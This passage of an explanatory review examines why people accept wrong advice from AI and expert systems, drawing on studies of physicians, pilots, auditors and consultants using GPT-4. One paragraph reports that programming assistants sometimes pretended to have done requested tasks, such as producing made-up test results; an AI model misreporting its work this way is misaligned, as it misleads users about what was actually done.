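Chanda and colleagues concluded that physicians had not deferred indiscriminately. They argued that automation bias would have led physicians to accept nearly all good advice and resist almost no bad advice. That standard is extreme, because physicians could resist some bad advice and still be biased toward accepting it. Physicians gave up a correct answer in 17 of those 48 decisions, which is not reassuring. The study had no group that reconsidered without advice, however, so it can't rule out that some of them would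 have changed their answers anyway.

Physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought no cited source supported the assistant's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. Since they rarely switched without seeing support, few were probably changing their minds at random. But the researchers did not assign supportive citations to some physicians and unsupportive ones to others, so the citations may not be why physicians switched. A physician already persuaded by the answer may have read its source more generously.

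The two medical studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, wrong advice made some physicians do worse. Only the newer study showed a net benefit, because its advice was usually right and it compared physicians with their own unaided answers.

### How planted errors differ from a model's own

Planting errors lets researchers show every physician the same ones. It also lets them test far fewer physicians than they would need to observe the same number of mistakes with a model that is right nine times out of ten. But planted errors differ from a current model's errors in several respects.

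Half of the recommendations in the trial by Qazi and colleagues were wrong, a far higher error rate than any in the dermatology study. In that study, the assistant was wrong on about one in eight of the 192 questions that three physicians rated. GPT-5, from August 2025, was also tested there without any retrieved sources, and answered 92.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 77.1% of open-ended questions based on recent case reports.

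If the loss per error stayed constant, the average loss would shrink in proportion to the share of advice that is wrong. Physicians who lose 28 points on each case with bad advice would lose 14 points on average when half of the advice is wrong and 3.5 points when an eighth of it is. But people may check less when errors are rare, in which case the loss from each error would be larger.

Wrong suggestions can sharply reduce radiologists' accuracy after a system has built up some credibility. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions for reading mammograms that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong.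 For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The review cautions against applying these figures to practice, partly because the system was simulated. The system also wasn't a chatbot, so fluent prose can't have caused the effect.

Planted errors may also fall on different cases from the ones a model would get wrong. A model's own mistakes should be more common on hard cases, some of which will be hard for physicians too, whereas a researcher can plant an error in a case that both would have got right. For example, a hypothetical physician might be right about 90% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones and, in either kind of case, give up a right answer half the time when the machine disagrees. Wrong advice would then lower the physician's accuracy by 45 percentage points on easy cases but only 20 on hard ones. An error in an easy case may be easier to spot, though, which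 would partly offset this difference.

The bad advice in the flight-planning experiment falls between these two kinds. The program produced the eastern route by its normal method, using real weather data, but Layton and colleagues chose the case because it would lead the program to that route. Their result is therefore good evidence about how people react to a genuine failure of the program, but it doesn't show how often they would encounter one.

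### Narrowing the search or replacing it

Advice could lead someone into an error in at least two ways. It could narrow what they consider, as the complete route did when it kept pilots from looking closely at the storm. It could also replace their own search, so that they never consider the problem at all.

The 1994 experiment supports the first of these, with a qualification. In Case 3 the automatic suggestion affected which questions pilots asked about each route, but didn't reduce the number of routes they considered. They rejected the western route after testing it for turbulence, but accepted the eastern route without a comparable test of its weak point.

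The published results of the trial by Qazi and colleagues don't show which of the two happened to its physicians. The results are scores, and a physician who copied ChatGPT's diagnosis would get the same score as one who considered five diagnoses and was persuaded to choose the wrong one. The physicians could also look at the recommendation before or after thinking about the patient. Both may have happened, in different physicians.

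The physicians in the dermatology study had already committed to an answer, so the assistant couldn't have replaced their search or narrowed it at the start. Something else must have led them to abandon the 17 right answers, most likely persuasion or self-doubt. The pilots with automatic suggestions couldn't have failed in this way, because they had no plan of their own to give up when the suggestion appeared.

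*Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent wording makes this kind of persuasion more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two broader reasons why people follow wrong advice from machines: they miss signs of an error, or they think the system's judgement is better than theirs. The pilots who never zoomed in on the storm fit the first reason, while a physician who drops a right answer after reading a confident wrong one fits the second.

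*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study, is a closer match for the automatic route planner because its AI suggestions appeared while physicians were still questioning a simulated patient and forming hypotheses. Smith et al. were worried about suggestions arriving at this stage. The study reports a signal of over-reliance, but that doesn't identify the step at which the physicians went wrong. Layton and colleagues made the same complaint about the label "over-reliance".

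A better test would randomly vary whether physicians see the advice before or after forming their own view, include a group with no advice, and have everyone think aloud. If early advice mainly narrows the search, physicians who see it first should mention fewer possibilities or examine them less evenly. If it replaces the search, they should mention hardly any.

### What carries over, and what helps

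People using language-model assistants still accept bad suggestions that they might have avoided alone, so the brittleness finding predicts the direction of the effect. The dermatology study is the best evidence for this, because it recorded what physicians thought beforehand and used errors a model had actually made. It covers only one specialty, and its questions had a fixed set of answers. It also concerns errors in general rather than strict brittleness. An assistant has no single blind spot like the planner's treatment of forecasts, and whether its users can tell where it will fail is a separate question.

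The size of the effect does not carry over, partly because researchers count it differently. The 17 abandoned answers in the dermatology study are 35% of the decisions in which a physician was right and the assistant wrong, but only 2.3% of all 736 decisions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice on tissue samples, reports a rate of about 7% because it divides 38 overturned judgements by all 560 assessments. The figure of four pilots in ten comes from one case that the researchers chose for its bad advice. The 40%, 35% and 7% therefore measure three different things. None of them predicts how often a physician using a current assistant will make a mistake, because that also depends on how often the assistant is wrong.

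The cause found in the pilots' experiment only partly carries over to language-model assistants. An assistant that offers a complete answer early could well narrow a user's thinking as the route planner did, though no trial discussed here has shown this. In the dermatology study, people also gave up right answers they already had, which the pilots' experiment wasn't designed to detect. "Overreliance" is too broad a label for these two causes, since a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

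One of the remedies suggested in 1994 has done badly so far. Layton and colleagues thought the computer might show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot would have to compare them. They also warned that users might fixate on whatever options it offered. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested a similar idea with 101 radiologists and uncorrected advice from GPT-4, a 2023 model. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation gave the same wrong one 25 to 31% of the time. Among those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses, 63 to 80% gave the wrong one at the top.

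This result counts against the hope that showing people alternatives is enough to make them weigh those alternatives properly, but it isn't a fair test of the original proposal. GPT-4 ranked its five diagnoses by likelihood, so the radiologists still had a favourite to follow, whereas two routes shown side by side need not include one. GPT-4 also made different mistakes in each format, and the mistakes in the lists may have been more tempting.

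Warnings look more promising. Layton and colleagues suggested an alert for routes that came too close to a developing storm. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial from the same group as the 2025 one, tested a similar idea with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. Every physician received recommendations with planted errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating based on three other language models' judgements. That half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other.

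However, planted errors probably make this remedy look better than it is. Other models can easily flag an error that a researcher has written into a recommendation, because they are unlikely to share it. But when a model makes its own error on a hard case, other models trained on similar text may make the same one, and then the light would be green. A planner that checked its route against three other planners would have gained nothing in Case 3 if all of them had treated the forecast as certain.

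The simplest of the older remedies is to ask people to explore the problem before they see the advice, which suits an assistant that responds only when asked. This should prevent the narrowing that Smith et al. described, but it can't fully prevent people from abandoning a right answer once they see the advice. Physicians in the dermatology study answered first and still gave up about a third of their right answers when the assistant was wrong. The program could also comment on the user's work instead of offering its own answer, but that approach needs separate evidence.

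## Knowing where the assistant will fail: users' models of an expert system and consultants with GPT-4

The pilots who accepted a poor route might have rejected it if they had remembered that the planner treated its forecast as certain. In 1987, Lehner and Zirk tested the related idea that people work better with an expert system when they understand how it reasons. Tolcott, Lehner and Mullin describe the experiment in *User-Interaction with Self-Learning Systems* (1989), a report for the US Air Force.

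Each participant had to solve a problem jointly with an expert system, and neither had access to all the data. Some participants received no explanation of how the program worked. Others learned about inference networks, which link pieces of evidence to the conclusions they support, and saw a diagram and a simple example of one at work. The researchers also varied whether the person and the program followed the same procedure.

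Suppose you and a program want to work out whether the neighbours are away. The program has recorded that their letterbox is full and their car is gone, and you saw a light come on last night. If you know the program only adds up the clues it has been given, you can tell that it has left out the light and that its conclusion should be weaker. If you don't know how it works, you can't tell whether it has already allowed for the light.

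Participants who understood the program's procedure did better, whether or not they used it themselves. Among those who understood it, the ones who used a different procedure did better than the ones who used the same one. Tolcott and colleagues took this to mean that people and expert systems can complement each other, provided the person knows the basis for the program's conclusions. This is plausible, because two solvers with the same procedure will tend to make the same mistakes.

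The participants were not experts, however, and the task was simple enough to learn in a short training session. Tolcott and colleagues therefore ran a study with eight Air Force specialists who select targets for air strikes. The specialists had to explain why a simulated program had ranked its targets as it did, and half of them received a one-page summary of the program's seven steps. The four with the summary judged 65% of the possible reasons correctly, compared with 56% for the others. The report's abstract presents this as a finding, but the difference was not statistically significant in the report's own analysis.

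### What it is worth to know where a program fails

In *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, Lehner, Mullin and Cohen used probability theory to show that considering each piece of advice on its merits is counterproductive for users who can't tell when the program, or they themselves, will probably be wrong. Such users would do better to accept all of the advice or ignore all of it.

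A birdwatcher might use an app that names birds from their song. If the app is right 80% of the time, she is right 60% of the time, and she overrules it in a random fifth of cases, the two together are right 76% of the time (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 60). Overruling at random can't make them more accurate than the app alone, because the result is a weighted average of the app's accuracy and her lower accuracy.

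Now suppose she has noticed that traffic noise makes the app less accurate. Near busy roads, where she makes a fifth of her recordings, it is right only 40% of the time, and elsewhere it is right 90% of the time. Her own accuracy is 60% in both places. If she overrules the app only near busy roads, the two together are right 84% of the time (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60). She overrules it as often as before, but the result is now four points better than the app alone instead of four points worse. (These numbers are invented.) She could not have learned when to overrule the app from advice to be more sceptical.

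### Why people can learn a narrow program's failures

An expert system has a stated field, so a physician could know in advance that MYCIN was not built for cholera. It also repeats its errors, so an owner who has seen the houseplant program misjudge a papyrus can recognise the mistake the next time. With enough experience, a user could in principle list the cases the system gets wrong.

To learn from a system's mistakes, users have to find out that its advice was wrong, which is easy with a dying plant but harder with a patient who might have recovered anyway. This also doesn't help the first time a system fails, since neither MYCIN nor the route planner warned users when it couldn't handle a case.

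Even a recurring error can be hard to notice. Whenever a base had only one or two aircraft parked outside shelters, the simulated program in the Air Force study assigned a high value to attacking them. Tolcott and colleagues thought this contradicted any reasonable answer, but they noticed it only after scoring the participants' responses.

They also worried about programs that could change their own knowledge, since users might not be able to keep up. Language-model assistants raise a similar problem whenever a developer releases a new model. A user's list of exceptions may then include tasks that the assistant can now do, and omit new ones that it can't do.

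### Consultants inside and outside GPT-4's abilities

The best-known experiment on the uneven abilities of language-model assistants used GPT-4 in 2023, when it was the most capable model available. In the journal version, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) call the limit of AI's abilities a "jagged" frontier because tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it.

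The team worked with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half of them developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 tasks, such as dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. Pretests had shown that GPT-4 could do these tasks usefully from simple requests. The other half advised a fictitious company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet that looked complete and notes from interviews with company insiders. The notes contained details that changed the right answer. The team designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant simply pasted in the materials.

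Within each half, the team randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after an overview of how to write good prompts.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of answers to the shoe tasks (out of 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Correct recommendation in the brand case | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time on the brand case | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |

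On the shoe tasks, GPT-4 improved the work of both stronger and weaker consultants, and the weaker ones gained most. On the brand case, access to GPT-4 lowered the share of correct recommendations by an average of 19 percentage points. Most consultants with GPT-4 still got the case right, so they can't all have copied its answer. Graders who didn't know the right answer rated recommendations from consultants with GPT-4 as more coherent and persuasive, even when those recommendations were wrong.

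If anything, the overview made the loss larger. The gap of about 11 points between the two groups with GPT-4 is suggestive but could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Even so, it is a poor result for a remedy that many employers would try first. Lehner and Zirk taught people how a program reasoned, whereas this overview taught people how to use GPT-4 effectively, which may have encouraged them to use it where they shouldn't have.

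Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that the consultants couldn't easily see where the frontier lay. This is a reasonable interpretation, but the main results don't establish it, because they measure the consultants' work, not their forecasts of GPT-4's errors. Consultants with GPT-4 also spent 7 to 11 minutes less on the brand case. Some may have suspected that GPT-4 could miss something in the interviews but not bothered to check. A reason to slow down would have helped those consultants more than better knowledge of GPT-4's limits.

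The experiment also doesn't show that success on easy tasks misled people on a hard one, because different consultants did the shoe tasks and the brand case. The loss comes from a single case that the team designed so that GPT-4 would fail, much as the flight-planning researchers chose a case their planner would get wrong. An employer therefore can't use the result to estimate how often such cases come up.

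The result is also dated. Dell'Acqua and colleagues report results only for GPT-4, and they point out that a new model can bring any given task inside the frontier. A current model might well solve the brand case unaided, but that wouldn't make professional spreadsheet work safe in general, since current models still scored poorly on the spreadsheet test described earlier.

### What people infer from a good answer

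When an assistant has no stated field, people have to judge its abilities from the answers they have seen. If it correctly explains a difficult tax rule, they may expect it to add up their receipts correctly too. This would be a sensible inference about an accountant, because people who understand tax law can nearly always add.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of people learning whether a model's answer was right or wrong and then judging where else it might succeed. The examples covered 79 tasks from two standard tests of language models. Language-processing software could predict these judgements, so people generalise in fairly consistent ways, but the models' successes often didn't follow the same pattern. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could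 do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

An invented example shows how a better model can lead to more wrong answers. Someone has 100 questions. A weak model makes obvious mistakes, so they trust it with only 20 questions, and it gets 19 right and 1 wrong. A strong model impresses them, so they trust it with 80, and it gets 72 right and 8 wrong.

| | Weak model: 19 right, 1 wrong | Strong model: 72 right, 8 wrong |
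| --- | --- | --- |
| Each mistake costs $2 | Gain of $17 | Gain of $56 |
| Each mistake costs $20 | Loss of $1 | Loss of $88 |

Even if the strong model is better at every one of the 100 questions, it does more damage when mistakes have serious consequences, because its user trusts it with more of the questions it gets wrong.

A careful person would give the assistant fewer questions as mistakes became more serious, but this helps only if they hold back the questions it is likely to get wrong. Someone who worries only about the tax rule may check that answer, which was right, and miss an error about the receipts.

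Vafa and colleagues studied models from 2024 or earlier, so the finding about GPT-4 may not apply to current ones. As a model approaches perfect accuracy, users who misjudge where it will fail are less likely to rely on a wrong answer, because it gives fewer of them. The danger is greatest when a model is accurate enough for people to trust it broadly but still makes too many errors to justify that trust.

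### Do modern assistants fail less predictably?

The claim that language-model assistants fail less predictably than expert systems did could mean that they fail more often, that they fail where people don't expect them to, or that they don't fail in the same way twice.

How often a program fails has little to do with how predictable its failures are. A plant program that gets 30% of its cases wrong is easy to work with once its owner knows that all the errors involve marsh plants. The errors of a program that gets 3% wrong, scattered over every kind of plant, are much harder to predict, but most people would still get better advice from it. By Lehner, Mullin and Cohen's reasoning, a user who can't tell which 3% is wrong should probably accept everything, unless the mistakes are very serious or easy to check for.

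The central study of where models fail is *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (2024), in which Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared the errors of several model families with how hard people found the tasks. Tasks that were easy for people tended to be easier for the models too. But even the larger, more heavily trained models made mistakes on easy tasks, so there was no level of difficulty at which a user could safely stop checking.

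The title of Universitat Politècnica de València's press release, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, is easy to misread, because the larger models did better on difficult tasks. But they also tended to give plausible wrong answers where they might have avoided the question, as Andreas Kaltenbrunner, an outside researcher, explained to Science Media Centre Spain. For example, an older model might answer 50 of 100 questions and get 40 right, while a newer one answers all 100 and gets 75 right. The newer model is more useful in most respects, but its user has 25 wrong answers to catch instead of 10.

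Zhou and colleagues later published dozens of examples of similar problems in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those models also date from 2024, and hand-picked examples can't show how common a problem is. The somewhat newer results described earlier, on olympiad mathematics and reading clocks, are consistent with these examples.

An assistant's errors could still form patterns that people can learn, even if the patterns are not the ones they would guess. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for such patterns with two measures:

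- **Coverage:** the share of all the model's errors that fall within a group of similar questions.
- **Error ratio:** the number of wrong answers in that group divided by the number of right ones.

Suppose an assistant makes 100 errors on a large set of cooking questions. Sixty of the questions involve adjusting a recipe for more guests, and the assistant gets 20 wrong and 40 right. These questions have a coverage of 20% (20 of the 100 errors) and an error ratio of 0.5 (20 wrong answers divided by 40 right ones). A pattern with low coverage is hardly worth learning, and one with a low error ratio leads people to reject too many right answers.

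The team applied these measures to 4,900 school mathematics problems, grouped by the skill each required. They counted a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning that the model got at least a third of the group wrong. GPT-3.5 had five such patterns, which covered 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o, from 2024, had only one, which covered 11.2%, so a person who had learned it perfectly would have had no warning of almost nine in ten of the model's errors.

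This suggests that it becomes harder to learn where models make errors as they improve, but the cut-off exaggerates the trend because a more accurate model will almost inevitably have fewer groups in which it gets a third of the answers wrong. A lower cut-off would probably reveal more patterns, though each would be a weaker sign that the model's answer is wrong.

The claim about repetition is the most convincing, because the study described earlier found little improvement in the consistency of AI agents. If an assistant fails at some kind of task 30% of the time, at random, about a third of the people who try it three times will see no failure (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34%). They may reasonably conclude that it can do the task. Someone who watched the houseplant program misjudge three papyruses would not conclude that it could judge them correctly.

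### Whether experience improves people's forecasts

Most people use the same assistant repeatedly, so they might learn its weaknesses anyway. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested a simple form of this learning in four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the researchers had the model argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

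When participants found out the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the model that had always been wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that had always been right did no better, at 38%. Participants generally started out trusting the model and became warier only when they had evidence against it.

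These results are discouraging because a model that is always wrong should be the easiest kind to recognize as unreliable. But the researchers chose questions that people find hard. A separate group of students got only 47% of them right, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, so participants had little chance of spotting errors unaided. Five conversations are also few compared with months of use. And the experiments tested whether people learn how often a model is right, which is easier than learning where it goes wrong.

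People who know a subject can provide some of the feedback themselves. In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), most participants said they could generally tell when ChatGPT was right, especially on familiar subjects, and some had become more cautious after noticing errors. These are self-reports, so they leave out any errors the participants missed. If the reports are accurate, people learn most about an assistant's limits in subjects they already know well, where they need its help least.

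The assistant's replies can also hide its limits. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined what happened when programmers asked for something the model could not do. Sometimes it refused, qualified its answer or steered them towards another task. But it also attempted some requests without mentioning any limitation, or pretended to have done what they asked. A programmer who asks an assistant to test some code learns about its limits if it replies "I can't run code", but a made-up test result leads them to believe that it can.

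*Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) followed people as they learned what kinds of mistakes a speech translation system makes. Those with a fluent or intermediate command of the original language improved steadily, while those with only basic knowledge struggled. Participants found incomplete translations and garbled sounds easy to notice, but not errors related to the topic. The system was not a chat assistant, but the difference between people who can and can't check the original probably applies to chatbots too.

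The same study gives some reason for caution about showing users where a machine may be wrong. Highlighting possible errors in a translation encouraged over-reliance, perhaps because people assumed the rest was correct. Showing a transcript of the original speech worked better because people could check the translation against it, whereas they had to take the highlighting on trust. The traffic-light ratings in the later physicians' trial improved diagnostic scores, but the trial's main result doesn't show whether physicians became better at predicting ChatGPT's errors on cases without a rating.

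### Whether teaching people about the machine still works

Lehner and Zirk's finding carries over only in part. When Stringham and colleagues taught people a model's failure patterns, those people became better at predicting when it would be wrong, but their accuracy when working with it did not improve. The teaching may still have worked, since a person can correctly distrust an answer and be unable to find a better one. The birdwatcher gains from knowing about traffic noise only because she does better than the app near roads. If she were right just 30% of the time there, less often than the app, she should keep accepting its answers even though most of them would be wrong.

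The 1987 experiment can't be used to estimate the size of the benefit for language-model assistants, because it measured joint performance on one simple task, while the clearest modern gain is in people's forecasts.

Expert systems and language-model assistants differ most in how well users can understand why they fail. A person could follow an expert system's method and work out what the program would do with a particular fact. A consultant who knows that a language-model assistant learned from vast amounts of text can't predict from that whether it will overlook a remark in an interview. People have to learn where the assistant fails largely from its past performance, which takes longer, and what they learn goes out of date with each new model.

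The remedy therefore has to change from explaining the method to showing people where the assistant has failed. Software could help find patterns in these failures, but the methods Stringham and colleagues tried had mixed success even when the patterns were already known. An employer could instead check a sample of the assistant's answers on its own recurring tasks, tell staff which ones were wrong, and repeat the exercise after each change of model. This would provide the feedback that people needed in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, and it would reveal errors in the work that the employer's staff actually do. It would work best for frequent tasks with verifiable answers and would do little for a one-off problem like the brand case.

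## Explanations and fluent wording: why wrong advice is believed

Someone with a one-off problem has no record of how the assistant did on similar ones, so they have to judge its answer by reading it. Language-model assistants write fluently and usually give reasons. But in experiments from the 1990s, people also believed wrong advice from expert systems, even though it could read like a list of rules, so fluent writing may not fully explain why people believe an assistant's wrong answers.

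### Agreeing with a program that was wrong

Dijkstra (1999), in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, asked why people sometimes agree with an expert system that is wrong. Of the 71 participants, 36 agreed with the incorrect advice every time. They reported less mental effort, rated the cases as easier and did worse on recall questions than the other 35.

Dijkstra explained this with the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory of persuasion from social psychology, which holds that people who are willing and able to think about a message judge it by its arguments, while others go by cues such as the apparent expertise of its source. Someone buying a mattress might compare test results, or might take the one that a salesperson in a white coat recommends. Dijkstra concluded that the people who always agreed had hardly studied the advice and simply trusted the program.

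The recall scores make this more convincing than the reports of effort alone would, because people who had studied the advice should have remembered more of it. But the experiment compared people by how they had behaved, so low effort may have been a result of agreement as well as a cause. A person who thinks the advice is obviously right has little reason to study it. The 36 may also include people who would have reached the same wrong conclusion unaided.

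An earlier experiment suggests one reason for such trust. Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998), in *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, showed 84 people the same arguments, attributed to either an expert system or a human adviser. People thought the expert system was more objective and rational. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice was attributed to an expert system and written as if-then rules. The stilted format apparently didn't hurt the program's reputation, and may have helped it by matching what people expected from a computer. But these results concern people's opinions of the advice and don't show how often they would have acted on it.

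### The explanations that auditors found convincing

Expert systems could also give reasons. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, had 20 practising auditors evaluate the conclusions of a simulated expert system for auditing, with three kinds of explanation. The houseplant program described earlier could offer all three when it advises an owner to repot:

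- A trace lists the steps the program took. The leaves were yellow and the soil was wet, so rule 1 applied, and the pot had no drainage hole, so rule 2 applied.
- A justification gives the reason behind a rule. Roots in waterlogged soil get too little oxygen and start to rot.
- A strategy explanation describes the overall plan. The program looks for watering problems first because they are a common cause of yellow leaves.

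Explanations made the program's advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes the most. The dissertation *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation* also found that whether a system gave justifications affected most of people's impressions of it, even how easy they found it to use.

This preference makes sense because a trace shows that the program followed its rules, but an auditor also wants to know whether the rules are good. A justification addresses this, but it would be the same for a papyrus, even though papyrus likes wet soil. The trace would at least let the plant's owner notice that the program had never considered the species.

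Ye and Johnson measured changes in the auditors' beliefs about the program's conclusions, not how well the auditors could tell right conclusions from wrong ones. They expected the results to hold in other fields where decisions have serious consequences and are hard to verify. A persuasive justification for a wrong conclusion could do the most damage in those fields, because the mistake might go unnoticed for years.

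Users of expert systems often had to ask for an explanation, as physicians using MYCIN did by typing WHY. The dissertation suggests that even a single required keypress may affect whether people look at an explanation. Assistants usually give reasons without being asked, and these most resemble justifications because they are arguments that the answer is right.

### Reasons for right and wrong answers

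Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured the effect of such reasons. They asked 308 US adults eight difficult yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil (about half do). Each question came with a prewritten answer from "Theta", a fictional assistant. The team had produced Theta's text with ChatGPT and Perplexity AI, both running GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Theta was right half the time, but participants didn't know this. Some answers were a single sentence, and others came with an explanation, links to three sources, or both.

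| How often people gave the same answer as Theta | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Without sources, an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by almost 5. The team reported no statistically significant difference between the two increases, so there is little evidence that explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Sources did help when there was no explanation, raising agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by 10.

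A single wrong sentence, with no reasons or sources, got 78% agreement, partly because the team chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. Many participants would probably have been wrong anyway. But the result also means that most of the people who went along with a wrong answer didn't need an eloquent argument to do so.

Whether explanations do more good than harm depends on how often the assistant is right. With Theta, people answered about 48% of questions correctly when they saw explanations alone and 53% when they saw sources alone. If they responded the same way to an assistant that was right 90% of the time, explanations would do better, with 72% correct (0.9 × 78.2 + 0.1 × 17.2) against 69% for sources (0.9 × 73.4 + 0.1 × 31.8). The two break even when the assistant is right about 75% of the time. So explanations that make people more likely to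 accept any answer, right or wrong, are useful when the assistant is nearly always right. Someone who stands to lose much more from accepting a wrong answer than from rejecting a right one might still prefer sources alone.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One from Theta included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave the population as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The team didn't assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have been easier. Still, 70% agreement is high for answers that a careful reader could have rejected without looking anything up.

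Sources helped, but most people ignored them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and only 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source still gave the wrong answer almost two thirds of the time, but they were correct more often (37.0%) than people who saw links and didn't open any (24.2%). People who click may be more careful to begin with, so clicking may not explain the whole difference.

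The links in this experiment also led to real pages that were relevant and mostly accurate. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, so irrelevant or invented citations could also make an assistant's answers more convincing, without helping anyone catch its mistakes. The physicians in the dermatology study described earlier were much more likely to abandon a right answer when they thought a cited source supported the wrong one.

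Asking the assistant for more reasons may not help much either. Before the main experiment, the same team watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first response was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. Participants then repeated the tasks with follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. Over 47 repeated tasks, people corrected a wrong answer only three times, but their confidence rose 19 times and fell eight times. The sample is too small to give reliable rates, but it suggests that a longer conversation can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

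### Sounding unsure

An assistant could also tell people that its answer may be wrong. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But*, an experiment in which 404 people answered hard medical questions. Three of the four groups saw answers from a fictional search engine that was right half the time. For one group, half of the search engine's answers included a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems", and the third saw no hedges.

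First-person hedges made people less confident in the system, less likely to agree with it, and more accurate in their own answers. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

The team attached hedges to right and wrong answers alike, so people could not use a hedge to tell whether a particular answer was wrong. The hedges could improve accuracy only by changing what people did next, perhaps by prompting some of them to look up the answer, since they were free to use other resources. In an exploratory analysis, the team attributed the gain to less reliance on wrong answers, which is consistent with this explanation, but some over-reliance remained.

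People respond to small differences in wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". This sensitivity would be useful if the phrases tracked accuracy. MYCIN's "weakly suggestive evidence" at least corresponded to a number in the program. But in the research that Kim and colleagues reviewed, on models from before 2025, expressions of confidence and doubt matched accuracy poorly. Hedging every answer would probably just lead people to reject more correct ones.

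### A record of reasoning and an argument for an answer

Theta's explanations differ from a rule trace in how they were produced. The team asked GPT-4o why an answer was correct, whether the answer was actually right or wrong, and the model supplied reasons. Both kinds of explanation resembled what the model wrote when the team simply asked it the question.

MYCIN's WHY command displayed the rule the system was actually applying, so the explanation could be evidence of a mistake. A language-model assistant's explanation need not describe how the model reached its answer. The assistant may mention that a plant is a papyrus and still recommend the wrong treatment, or give a reason that had no bearing on the recommendation.

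Many people don't realise this. Nine of the 16 think-aloud participants believed that ChatGPT's responses described, at least to some extent, how it had reached its answers. Some got this impression from its step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, and others from its citations. Three firmly rejected the idea. One of them argued that developers had trained ChatGPT to produce text that looks like an explanation because people find it useful.

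The difference between the two kinds of explanation probably doesn't affect the decision of a user who checks neither. The people who always agreed with Dijkstra's expert system had hardly studied its advice, so a perfect trace of its reasoning would have helped them little. Most people who saw Theta contradict itself also accepted its wrong answer. In both cases, people may have treated the explanation mainly as a sign that there were reasons for the advice.

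The difference between an expert system's trace and an assistant's explanation matters more in the long run, because not every user has to check the trace. If one plant owner in fifty reads it, notices that the system never asked about species, and reports the problem, the builders can add a rule that also helps the other 49. A careful reader of an assistant's explanation can catch a false claim, but can't tell from the text what led the model to make it, so developers have a harder time acting on a report. The reader also has to check the claim against something outside the conversation, which may be why sources helped people spot wrong answers and explanations didn't.

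### Persuasion by volume

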